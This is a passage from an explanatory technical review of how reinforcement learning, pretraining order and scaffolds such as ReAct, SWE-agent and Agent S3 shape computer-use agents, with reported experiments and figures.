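Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the starting model's. Failed attempts received a reward of −1, so this training may have worked by moving probability away from wrong answers and towards untried ones. During ordinary RL, the model also became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

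Longer training with a better-designed reward can go further. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that the starting model never solved in any sampled attempt. Training first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only programs that passed all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then it found the key strategy, and its pass@k approached 100%. This is strong evidence that RL can teach a model to solve tasks it never solved when sampled before training, but the model relied on partial credit to get started. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), reports that ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, produced lasting gains on some hard coding tasks and plateaued on others.

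The distance between a task and the model's existing skills seems to explain much of the disagreement. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at pass@128 only when pretraining left room for improvement and the RL tasks were difficult but within reach. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on an arithmetic puzzle and found that they could recombine familiar sub-steps into solutions with new structures. But the RL-trained models in *OMEGA* (2025) still scored near zero in most settings when mathematics problems required a different kind of strategy.

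Recombination matters more for agents because their tasks consist of many steps. In the search experiment described earlier, Zhai and colleagues compared the model before and after RL, with 64 attempts and up to five rounds of search. On the two-step questions, the RL-trained model gained five problems and lost one. They read this as an expansion of ability, but the margin is thin, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if the two models were equally good. Adding a set of questions with two independent searches brings the total to ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. On mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the RL-trained model gained three and lost three.

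Supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems had the opposite effect: the number of two-step questions the model could solve fell from 77 to 73. The RL-trained model solved nine of these questions that the fine-tuned model never did, while the fine-tuned model solved only one that the RL-trained model didn't. The agent therefore seems to have learned something from its own practice that it did not learn from the expert examples.

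*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. On four interactive benchmarks, including database queries and multi-turn programming, the RL-trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. Their lead shrank when each attempt allowed fewer turns, and on some tasks they fell behind.

The improvement came largely from better actions after mistakes, rather than at every step. When Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations, the RL-trained one chose the better action in only 46.8% of programming states and 42.8% of states in a grid game. After they inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the RL-trained model finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model.

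On long tasks, it becomes harder to distinguish reliability from ability. With a 60% chance of success at each step of the 20-step task, a model has less than a 1% chance of solving it even once in 256 attempts, so by the pass@256 test it can't do the task. If RL raises the chance to 90% per step, a single attempt succeeds 12% of the time and pass@256 is practically 100%. The task is now solvable by that test, even though the model has learned no new kind of action. Better recovery from mistakes could have the same effect.

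Yue and colleagues' finding therefore holds up best for short problems and standard training recipes. On longer tasks, RL can assemble solutions that the starting model would almost never sample, as long as the model already has a reasonable chance of solving each part. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes such cases to RL combined with search, interaction or new information, which fits the experiments with partial credit and with tools. Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the results may differ for commercial agents with much more RL training. An agent usually gets one chance to send an email, so better reliability alone can make it usable.

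### What the prior leaves out

Pretraining teaches a model what usually happens, but it can't teach the model how a particular program will respond, especially one that few people have written about. In *PriorZero*, Xiong and colleagues call this a mismatch between the prior and the environment's dynamics (the rules by which actions change its state).

On Detective, a text game, an agent that simply asked the language model for each action stayed at a low score. A version of PriorZero with a frozen language model did well early on but then levelled off, because the model couldn't adapt to what the agent had learned about the game. Full PriorZero started more slowly than UniZero on Detective but later overtook it.

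The full method also updates the language model. It alternates between training the world model for 2,000 steps and the language model for 200, using the world model's estimates of how valuable each action was. A variant that trained the language model from the start gave it feedback from a still untrained world model, and performance on Zork1 collapsed. With the alternating schedule, the language model improved steadily in all four games even when the researchers tested it without the search, so it was learning things from play that its pretraining had not supplied.

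*SCALAR* (2026) treats a language model's proposals with similar caution, as hypotheses that may be wrong. The model proposes short skills, along with the conditions each requires and the effects it should have, and an agent learns to carry them out through RL.

These experiments took place in games, and PriorZero's text-game agents chose from a list of valid actions, so the results don't directly show how a prior behaves on unfamiliar office software. The five-click example suggests what could go wrong. Suppose an in-house expense program uses a button labelled "Archive" to submit a claim, and the model gives this button only a 0.1% chance of being the right fifth click. If the other four clicks stay at 60%, the chance of success drops to $0.6^4 \times 0.001$, or about one in 7,700, compared with one in 13 before. That makes the first reward 600 times rarer, though a sentence of documentation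 in the prompt could recover most of the loss without any training.

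## Do the capabilities have to be learned in this order?

Developers of current computer-use agents first train a language model and then teach it to operate a computer. Some researchers argue that the language model had to come first. Others see pretraining on human text as a shortcut that the field will eventually drop.

### The ordering argument

Andrej Karpathy argued in his October 2025 interview with Patel that "you have to get the language model first" before building computer-use agents. After RL agents learned to play Atari video games in about 2013, much of the field turned to games. Karpathy calls this "a misstep" because he didn't see how playing games would lead to an agent that could do an accountant's work. He thinks his own work on browser agents, in OpenAI's Universe project, had a better goal but lacked the representations that a language model supplies, meaning the network's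 internal encoding of what words and images mean.

Shunyu Yao, who built an early agent on a pretrained language model, makes a similar argument in *The Second Half* (2025). He divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the prior. For decades, researchers worked mainly on the algorithm. OpenAI then worked on environments, including World of Bits and Universe. Its agents mastered some difficult games, but their skills didn't transfer between domains, and they never came close to solving computer use. Yao concludes that the missing part was the prior, and that the algorithm may matter least of the three.

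Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent can learn from reward only if it sometimes earns some.
2. On a realistic computer task, an agent that starts from random weights almost never earns a reward in any number of attempts that its developers can afford.
3. Pretraining on text gives a network enough knowledge to earn rewards regularly.
4. Nothing else that developers can afford would do the same.

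So developers have to pretrain a language model before they train an agent. Karpathy and Yao mostly defend the first three premises and leave the fourth implicit, but much of the disagreement is about the fourth.

Yao's own experience also complicates the third. In 2019, he fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventures. The agent needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and it couldn't transfer what it had learned to a new one. Yao thinks this was because it couldn't reason before acting. A person in a new game might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help, and that a locked chest may contain one.

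In classical RL theory, letting an agent choose thoughts as well as actions should make learning harder. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but it is worth nothing if someone adds an endless supply of empty boxes. Most possible thoughts are like the empty boxes. Yao tentatively suggests that thinking can still help because pretraining on human reasoning makes a model more likely to produce useful thoughts.

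The conclusion can also be stronger or weaker. It could mean that the order is necessary, so that no practical amount of RL from random weights would produce a computer-use agent. It could also mean that other orders are possible but require more resources, or only describe what happened to work first. Karpathy says that the language model has to come first, but he also calls pretraining the "practically possible version" of what evolution did for animals, which sounds more like the second reading.

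### A direct test in Minecraft

The best test would train the same agent on the same tasks with the same RL, with and without pretraining. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) came close in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The agent saw the screen and used a mouse and keyboard. Its goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. Proficient players take more than 20 minutes on average. The agent received a reward for each item along the way, starting with logs, so the reward was much less sparse than in a typical computer task.

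The pretraining used video instead of text. The team collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, but these did not include the player's key presses and mouse movements. The team therefore paid people to play while it recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. The team used this model to label the internet videos, then trained a policy network to imitate the labelled actions.

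The team then ran RL from three starting points for about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 25 years of play.

| Starting point for RL | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward. It sometimes collected sticks but never learned to collect logs reliably. |
| Pretrained on video | A reward of about 13. It mined iron ore and made furnaces but could not smelt iron. |
| Pretrained on video, then fine-tuned on videos of the early game | A reward of 25. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. |

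Human players with the same goal and time limit reached those last three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

The controls help explain why the agent with random weights failed so early. To get a log, a player has to hit a tree for three seconds, or 60 steps at the agent's rate of 20 actions per second. A random policy that pressed the button for hitting at half of all steps would press it 60 times in a row about once in $2^{60}$ attempts, or roughly $10^{18}$. This is only an illustration, since the agent could learn to press the button more often, but it would need some reward to learn that.

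Coverage also matters beyond the first reward. The team suggests that the agent without the extra fine-tuning got stuck at smelting because the pretrained model was too unlikely to smelt, even when it had the materials. An agent can also lose skills before it needs them. When the team removed a penalty for drifting from the pretrained policy, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, probably because the agent had forgotten how to make later items while it was still learning to collect logs.

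This is strong evidence that pretraining can make an otherwise hopeless RL problem solvable. It doesn't prove that pretraining is necessary, because the pretrained agents also used more computation. Pretraining the team's largest model took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. The experiment supports learning by imitation before RL, but it doesn't show that the imitation has to start with language, because the network learned from video.

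AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, followed the same order. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how its network first learned to predict the actions in recorded human games, then used RL to maximise its win rate against a mixture of opponents. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. After RL, it was above 99.8% of active players, according to Google DeepMind (2019). An agent the team trained without human data was much weaker.

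### How much pretraining has to come first?

Even if RL needs some pretraining, developers might not have to finish pretraining before they start RL. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this on mathematics problems. They pretrained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained some copies directly with RL and others in the usual sequence, first to imitate written solutions and then with RL.

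After 4 billion tokens, 8% of the full run, the model solved about 2% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. RL raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, going straight to RL worked about as well as the usual sequence.

The earliest gains depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the 18% comes from a successful run. In one failed run, the model earned little more than the small reward for writing its answer in the right format. About 20% of the pretraining text was mathematics, which is unusually high, so the same amount of ordinary web text would probably be a worse starting point.

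On harder, competition-level problems, models that went straight to RL never caught up with those trained in the usual sequence. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model four times as large started with higher scores but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the original model's pretraining produced much larger gains. In a separate experiment on the easier problems, sampling 64 attempts per problem instead of five did not change the final score.

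The stages can even run at the same time. When Bansal and colleagues combined imitation and RL in every training step, the model solved more problems within 32 attempts than after the usual sequence, but its single-attempt success rate was lower. They also found that RL straight after pretraining improved both measures, whereas RL after imitation improved the single-attempt rate but slightly reduced the number of problems solved within 32 attempts. This suggests that the narrowing Yue and colleagues observed may come partly from the imitation stage.

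In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue looked for the minimum that pretraining has to supply. They trained small, 100-million-parameter models entirely on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The same arithmetic could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one setting, pretraining included problems with up to 20 arithmetic operations. In a rarer setting, it included only two-operation problems, and they varied the number of these problems.

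They then trained the models with RL on equal amounts of both settings. If the rare setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models still couldn't solve its problems after RL. If it had made up 1%, RL taught them to solve even its 20-operation problems. The models needed only a little exposure to the basics in pretraining, but RL couldn't make up for having almost none. A similar threshold might apply to an agent learning to use an unfamiliar program, though it is unlikely to be exactly 1%.

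Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text but on a narrower set of data, closer to the RL tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared different ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. On problems slightly longer than those in pretraining, the model did best on a single attempt when 20% of the computation went to RL. On the longest problems, it did better with 80%. Combining mid-training with RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on these problems.

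There is less evidence for software agents. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, to compare a model with and without mid-training. The mid-trained model started about two percentage points ahead and kept that lead through 20 steps of RL. This was a single run, and the team says 20 steps are too few to show whether mid-training increases what RL can add. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a larger effect in mathematics, where the OctoThinker project used mid-training to bring Llama models, which had responded poorly to RL, up to the level of Qwen models.

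*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies RL to next-token prediction. The model reasons about what comes next in ordinary text and gets a reward if it predicts the token correctly. But according to the survey, this method takes a lot of compute and needs a base model that can already reason.

Together, these experiments give little support to the idea that each stage has to finish before the next begins. But in all of them, RL started from a network that had already learned something by predicting text.

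### Games that needed no human data

DeepMind's Go programs are the best-known example of researchers removing human data and getting a better result. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts. A year later, AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, learned only by playing against itself, and beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. A similar network that DeepMind trained only on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within a day. AlphaZero then learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way.

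Go also gives a single reward at the end of a long sequence of moves, but these programs didn't get stuck, partly because they played against themselves. Two equally bad players each win about half the time, so each result carries a full bit of information from the very first game. A random policy on the five-click task, by contrast, learns almost nothing from an episode. As the player improves, so does its opponent, and the outcome stays uncertain. A task like renaming a file has no opponent to match the agent's skill.

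The programs also had the exact rules of Go, so they could search possible continuations before each move. The network then learned to imitate the results of that search, which gave it a useful training signal at every move instead of once per game.

Self-play isn't always enough. AlphaStar also used it, but still relied on human games. StarCraft players choose from far more possible actions and can't see most of what their opponent is doing, so two beginners playing at random probably rarely reach the situations a good player needs to learn from.

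DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, seems to contradict OpenAI's Minecraft result more directly. It learned to find diamonds starting from random weights and without human data. It trains a world model and practises using that model's predictions, which lets it learn more from each real step in the game.

But DreamerV3 also played with simpler controls. It could make an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster, so it didn't have to hold down a button for as long. OpenAI's agent had to open the crafting window and move items with the mouse. With those controls, proficient players took a median of 970 consecutive actions to make their first crafting table. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* points out that earlier agents that found diamonds had also used simplified controls. Both DreamerV3 and OpenAI's agent received rewards for intermediate items. Because the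 algorithm and the controls both differ, the two results don't show how much each contributed to DreamerV3's success.

These games had several advantages over office software:

| | Go and chess | Minecraft | Office software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place to practise | An exact simulator | The game itself | A virtual machine, but usually without the real colleagues, customers and accounts |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Almost nothing | Very little | Very little in a virtual machine, possibly a lot in a real mailbox |
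| Source of reward | The rules decide who won | A program detects each new item | Someone has to write a check for each kind of task |
| Beginner's chance of a reward | About half, against an equal opponent | Depends heavily on the controls | Practically zero on a long task |

Practice environments have become much cheaper. According to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company can run more than a million rollouts per hour on 80,000 virtual machines. At that rate, the average wait for a random policy to complete a task of $n$ clicks, each with a 2% chance of success, would be

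$$t_n = \frac{1}{10^6 \times 0.02^n} \text{ hours}$$

The five-click task would take about 13 days. A sixth click would raise this to almost two years, and a seventh to about 89 years. Faster episodes therefore make it feasible to learn short tasks from scratch, but long ones remain impractical unless the agent gets rewards for partial progress or a better starting point.

AlphaZero and DreamerV3 show that agents can learn complex behaviour without human data. But they don't show that this would be affordable for office work, where an agent can't get half of the available rewards by playing against itself and has to understand instructions that people wrote.

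### The case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, think that AI should depend much less on human data. Patel interviewed Sutton in 2025 and later put Sutton's case to Karpathy. He asked why, if animals learn to make sense of the world without language or labels, an AI system shouldn't be able to look at a computer screen and work out what is going on from scratch.

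Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra can run within minutes of birth, so it can't have learned this by trial and error; evolution built the ability into its brain. Since developers can't rerun evolution, Karpathy sees pretraining as a substitute, or "crappy evolution", that gets a system to the point where RL can work.

Patel wasn't fully convinced. The human genome contains about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He argued that evolution therefore mostly supplies a way of learning, while pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining stores facts but also produces general abilities, such as learning from the text in the context. He suspects that the stored facts sometimes hold agents back, because agents cope badly with situations unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much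 of this knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

The analogy with animals doesn't settle the question. If animals depend on what evolution gave them, a network with random weights is a poor model of a newborn animal. But evolution produced animal brains without any human text, through a process that resembles learning from a very sparse reward, which is a reason to doubt that text is necessary in principle. Because that process took hundreds of millions of years and a vast number of organisms, it is weak evidence of what a company could afford.

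Silver is more concerned with the limits of human data. In an interview with *Wired*, reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. He and Sutton predicted in their 2025 paper on the "Era of Experience" that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from experience. They expect experience eventually to far outpace the human data behind today's systems, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

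Go is the best evidence for this view, since the program trained without human data ended up stronger. A defender could generalize from these games that human data helps researchers get started until they find a method that works without it. But starting from human data doesn't limit a system to human performance. AlphaGo learned from human games and still beat Lee Sedol, and OpenAI's Minecraft agent made iron pickaxes more often than the human players did.

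Sutton also objects that current models stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

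The expense program with the misleading "Archive" button is a small example of Sutton's point. General text would not tell an agent what that button does, but pressing it once might. Still, developers could start from a pretrained model and let it keep learning, so his argument is a better reason to continue learning after pretraining than to skip pretraining.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build superintelligence through RL and world models, without relying on a language model. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reported in June that the company had chosen Google Cloud for its computing. In September, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, put its valuation at $5 billion and reported that it had recruited staff from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The company had apparently published no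 research results by then. If it trained a capable computer-use agent without human data, that would refute the claim that pretraining has to come first, but its funding and recruitment are not evidence that it can.

### Pretraining on recordings instead of text

Developers could also keep pretraining but replace most of the text with recordings of people using computers. This would supply the records of clicks that web text lacks.

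Standard Intelligence used this approach for FDM-1, extending the method from OpenAI's Minecraft project to general computer use. It first trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings for which contractors had supplied the actions. If a "K" appears on the screen, for example, the user probably pressed the K key. Some actions are harder to infer. Copying text leaves no visible trace until the user pastes it, so the model looks at later frames as well as earlier ones.

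The company used this model to label 11 million hours of video and trained FDM-1 on a portion of it. FDM-1 predicts the next key press or mouse movement from the preceding video and actions. A compact video format lets it fit almost two hours of video, at 30 frames per second, into one million tokens. FDM-1 doesn't write out reasoning before it acts. Standard Intelligence argues that this makes it better suited to continuous work, such as 3D modelling, than agents that look at occasional screenshots.

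The company also states that it trained FDM-1 without transferring anything from a language model. But the training data included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, partly to connect language with what happens on the screen. That is 25 times as much text as Bansal and colleagues used to pretrain their model. So FDM-1 tests whether a model can learn language and actions together, not whether it can learn to use a computer without language.

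An agent seems to need some language if people are to give it instructions. OpenAI's Minecraft model learned to act from video, but users couldn't ask it to perform a particular task. When the team also gave it the captions from the videos, it responded to instructions, but only weakly. A video shows what someone did, but often leaves out what they were trying to do and why.

So far, the evidence for FDM-1 comes from demonstrations and the company's own tests. In the demonstrations, it made a gear in the 3D program Blender and found a bug in a mock banking app. The tests covered typing, memory, hitting targets with the mouse, operating interfaces and computer-aided design. The company ran 5,000 rollouts per task for each saved version of the model. Training on automatically labelled video gave better results than training on the contractors' recordings for mouse control and operating interfaces.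 It worked less well for typing and understanding words, which the company attributes to errors in the labels.

In another test, the company fine-tuned FDM-1 on less than an hour of driving data, and it steered a car around a block in San Francisco using the arrow keys. At the start of fine-tuning, it correctly predicted left, right or no key 50% of the time, significantly more often than a version without video pretraining. This suggests that training on computer use can transfer to a quite different task, although predicting a key press is much easier than driving safely.

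Standard Intelligence gives no score on OSWorld or any other public benchmark, so readers can't compare its results with those of agents built on language models. Another group, p(doom), has released an open model that infers actions from screen recordings, so other researchers can try the labelling step themselves. According to p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, the group built the model on Qwen3-VL, a pretrained vision-language model, and evaluated it on 44 manually checked clips. The model is separate from FDM-1, so its results don't test the claims about FDM-1.

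Investors have nevertheless put $75 million into the approach, and Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* lists Karpathy among the company's angel investors and advisers. His involvement is compatible with his argument if the important thing is for a network to learn good representations before RL, whether from text or from video. To find out whether video can replace text, researchers would need to train two agents with the same amount of computation, one pretrained mainly on recordings and the other mainly on text, and give both the same RL on the same office tasks.

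## How does a scaffold turn a language model into an agent?

Developers who start from a pretrained language model can turn it into a simple agent with a few lines of code. *ReAct* (2022), which Shunyu Yao co-wrote, introduced the loop that many later scaffolds extend:

```
history = [instructions, goal]
repeat up to max_steps times:
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action is "finish": stop
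    observation = run(action)
    add thought, action and observation to history
```

A ReAct agent chooses from $\hat{A} = A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $A$ is the set of actions that affect the computer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts. For the budget task, it might write "there are three budget files, so I need the one from March", which changes nothing on the computer but stays in the history.

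Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts help. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that success on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, came mainly from worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test task. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could affect the results. The critique concerns the thoughts and examples, not the loop.

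### Adding components to the loop

Each component that developers add to this loop makes up for a weakness of the model, and each can fail in its own way.

A tool definition puts the name, purpose and arguments of a function, such as `send_email(to, subject, attachment)`, into the prompt. The model replies with a structured request, and the scaffold runs the function and returns the result. This lets the model act without working out a complicated sequence of commands. The model can still choose the wrong tool or invent an email address.

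To ground an action on a graphical screen, the scaffold takes a description of the target and a screenshot or accessibility tree, and returns coordinates or an interface element. *Agent S* lists the valid elements and restricts the model to actions on them, which helps a model that is poor at estimating pixel positions. This approach doesn't help if a program leaves its buttons out of the list. The survey *OS Agents* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of grounding to the large number of elements an agent can select.

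For long tasks, many scaffolds add a planning step that uses the goal and the current state to produce a list of subgoals, so the model is less likely to lose track of what remains. But a plan can go out of date. If the March budget turns out to exist only as an email attachment, a subgoal like "find the file in Documents" sends the agent to the wrong place.

The history eventually becomes too long for the model's context, or so full of old output that the relevant parts are hard to find. Context compression shortens the history, but it can drop details the agent needs later, such as a file path. The model also can't remember earlier sessions, so scaffolds with long-term memory save notes outside the model and add the relevant ones to the prompt of a new task. These notes can mislead the agent if they describe an old version of a program.

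A check takes an action and its result and returns whether the action worked, ideally with an explanation. It can be ordinary code, such as a test that a renamed file exists, or another model call that compares two screenshots. Checks help because models often continue as if an action worked when it didn't. But a model that checks its own work may repeat its original misreading.

When a check fails, the scaffold can add the error message to the history and call the model again. Retries correct occasional slips, but they waste the budget if the model keeps making the same mistake, and they can do damage by repeating an action that already went through, such as sending an email.

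The scaffold can also run the whole task several times and have a judge select one attempt. This helps because a model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The method still fails if no attempt succeeds or if the judge picks a failed one.

Finally, a subagent handles part of the task with its own instructions and history, then returns a short report. The main model doesn't have to process pages of intermediate output, but it may fail to detect errors in the report.

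### SWE-agent: a command interface for code

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) designed SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing real bugs in Python projects. They found that models struggled with the ordinary Linux shell, which has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and gives no feedback on an invalid edit. They added a small set of commands suited to a language model, which they call an agent-computer interface.

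An agent usually starts by finding the right file. Commands such as `find_file` and `search_dir` return at most 50 matches. If there are more, the scaffold prompts the model to narrow its search. The `open` command then shows up to 100 numbered lines of the file and the number of lines above and below them.

In one example, the agent opens a 3,093-line file of code for solving equations. The model writes that the code should check whether all the powers are the same, then uses `edit 404:407` with the replacement text. The scaffold runs a linter, a program that detects coding errors such as bad syntax. If the edit passes, the scaffold shows the model the updated lines. Otherwise, it discards the edit, shows the model the error and prompts it to try again.

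The scaffold also shortens the history by keeping the last five observations in full and reducing each older one to a single line. When a reply is in the wrong format, the scaffold sends an error message and calls the model again, then removes all but the first of these messages from the history. If an attempt costs more than $4, the agent submits its edits so far and the attempt ends.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11.0% for the same model in a plain shell. The average cost of a solved task rose from $1.46 to $1.67. Yang and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

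| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Full history instead of the last five observations | 15.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |

The editor made the biggest difference. More surprisingly, showing search matches one at a time worked worse than having no search commands at all. Yang and colleagues modelled this search on editors for people, who can skip matches that look irrelevant, but the model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

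Without the demonstration, the agent solved only five fewer tasks out of 300, so that difference could easily be chance. The drops of 16 to 23 tasks for the bottom three rows are more convincing. These figures all come from a model released in 2023, and newer models may depend less on the interface. Yang and colleagues also designed the interface around GPT-4 Turbo, although Claude 3 Opus reached 13.0% with it.

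### Agent S: planning, grounding and choosing among attempts

A model that plans well may still be poor at grounding, so *Agent S2* (2025) uses general-purpose models for planning and specialist models for grounding. A "Manager" divides the goal into subgoals, and a "Worker" chooses the actions.

*OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes one run of the system. First, a model retrieves notes on the most similar earlier task, and it can search the web. For the budget task, the Worker might later decide to "click the Attach button in the message window". A smaller vision model, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, turns this into coordinates, and ordinary code makes the click. Another model call checks the new screenshot to see whether the click had the intended effect, and the result informs the next decision.

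In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) changed two parts of this design to make Agent S3. They removed the Manager and let one model revise the plan whenever necessary. They also added a coding subagent for jobs such as editing hundreds of spreadsheet cells. The subagent writes and runs code within a fixed step budget, then returns a summary and a checklist the main agent can use to inspect the result on screen.

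| OSWorld, GPT-5, up to 100 steps | Success | Model calls per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 | 48.8% | 74 | 39 minutes |
| Agent S2 without the Manager | 57.9% | 41 | 19 minutes |
| Agent S3 | 62.6% | 35 | 15 minutes |

Removing the separate planner made the agent more accurate and about twice as fast. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that a planner adds little because current models can keep a short plan in context, and that its subgoals can become outdated.

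They then ran Agent S3 ten times per task and built a system called Behavior Judge to select one rollout. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes another desktop agent, calls the method Behavior Best-of-N. Comparing ten rollouts directly would mean reading hundreds of screenshots, so a model first writes a short summary of each rollout.

For every click, this model receives a screenshot taken before the click, with the click position marked, and one taken three seconds after, with a close-up of the same area. It then writes an account of what changed. If the agent clicked beside "Save" and wrongly assumed the file was saved, the account should reveal the mistake. A judge then reads all ten accounts, along with the first and last screenshots, and picks one as if answering a multiple-choice question.

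Selecting among several rollouts raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.6% to 69.9% and GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. Comparing the rollouts with one another was important, since GPT-5 Mini reached only 50.4% when a different judge scored each rollout separately from 1 to 5. Selecting from five GPT-5 rollouts and five Claude Opus 4.5 rollouts gave 72.6%, about the same as the human score of 72.36%.

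Ten rollouts take about 350 model calls per task, plus the calls to write the accounts and choose the winner. The method also needs a separate copy of the computer for each rollout, because ten rollouts in a real mailbox might send Dana ten emails.

### How errors compound

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $r$, that every step must be right, and that the steps are independent. It completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

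$$P = r^n$$

At 99% reliability per step, this gives $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$ for a 30-step task, but only $0.99^{318} \approx 0.04$ for a 318-step task.

Checking changes the calculation considerably. If the scaffold detects and repairs a fraction $c$ of the errors before they do any harm, then

$$P = \left(1 - (1-r)(1-c)\right)^n$$

With $c = 0.9$, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The success rate rises from 74% to 97% on the 30-step task and from 4% to about 73% on the 318-step task. Making ten complete attempts at the longer task without correction, with a judge that always recognises a success, would raise the success rate to only about 34%. So on long tasks, catching errors early can be much better than starting again.

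These figures assume that checks raise no false alarms. If a check wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, the agent would repeat about 16 steps of the longer task. Repeating a step can be harmless, as with retyping a file name, but it could also submit a payment twice. An agent must also be able to repair the errors it detects. Zhu and colleagues found that RL mainly improved this ability in their agents.

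The assumption of independence is crude, partly because steps differ in difficulty. A 74% success rate could come from 30 steps at 99% each, or from 29 easy steps and one that fails 26% of the time. In the second case, adding more easy steps would hardly reduce the success rate. Errors also affect one another. An agent that opens the wrong budget file may carry out every later step perfectly and still send Dana the wrong document, though many wrong clicks do no harm.

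Repeated attempts are not independent either. GPT-5 reached only 69.9% on OSWorld when Behavior Judge chose among ten rollouts. If each attempt at every task had an independent 62.6% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The judge's mistakes explain part of the gap, but the gap also suggests that some tasks are much harder than others and that the model often fails them for the same reason each time.

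### When components get in each other's way

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested whether extra scaffold components help or harm an agent by switching five of them on and off in all $2^5 = 32$ combinations. The components were planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each was a short block of text in the prompt, such as an instruction to make a plan before every action.

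The tests covered mathematics problems from GSM8K and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. HotpotQA scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Components in the prompt | HotpotQA, 8B | HotpotQA, 70B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
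| Tools only | 0.233 | 0.369 | 22% |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 | 0.441 | 43% |
| All five | 0.177 | 0.372 | 24% |

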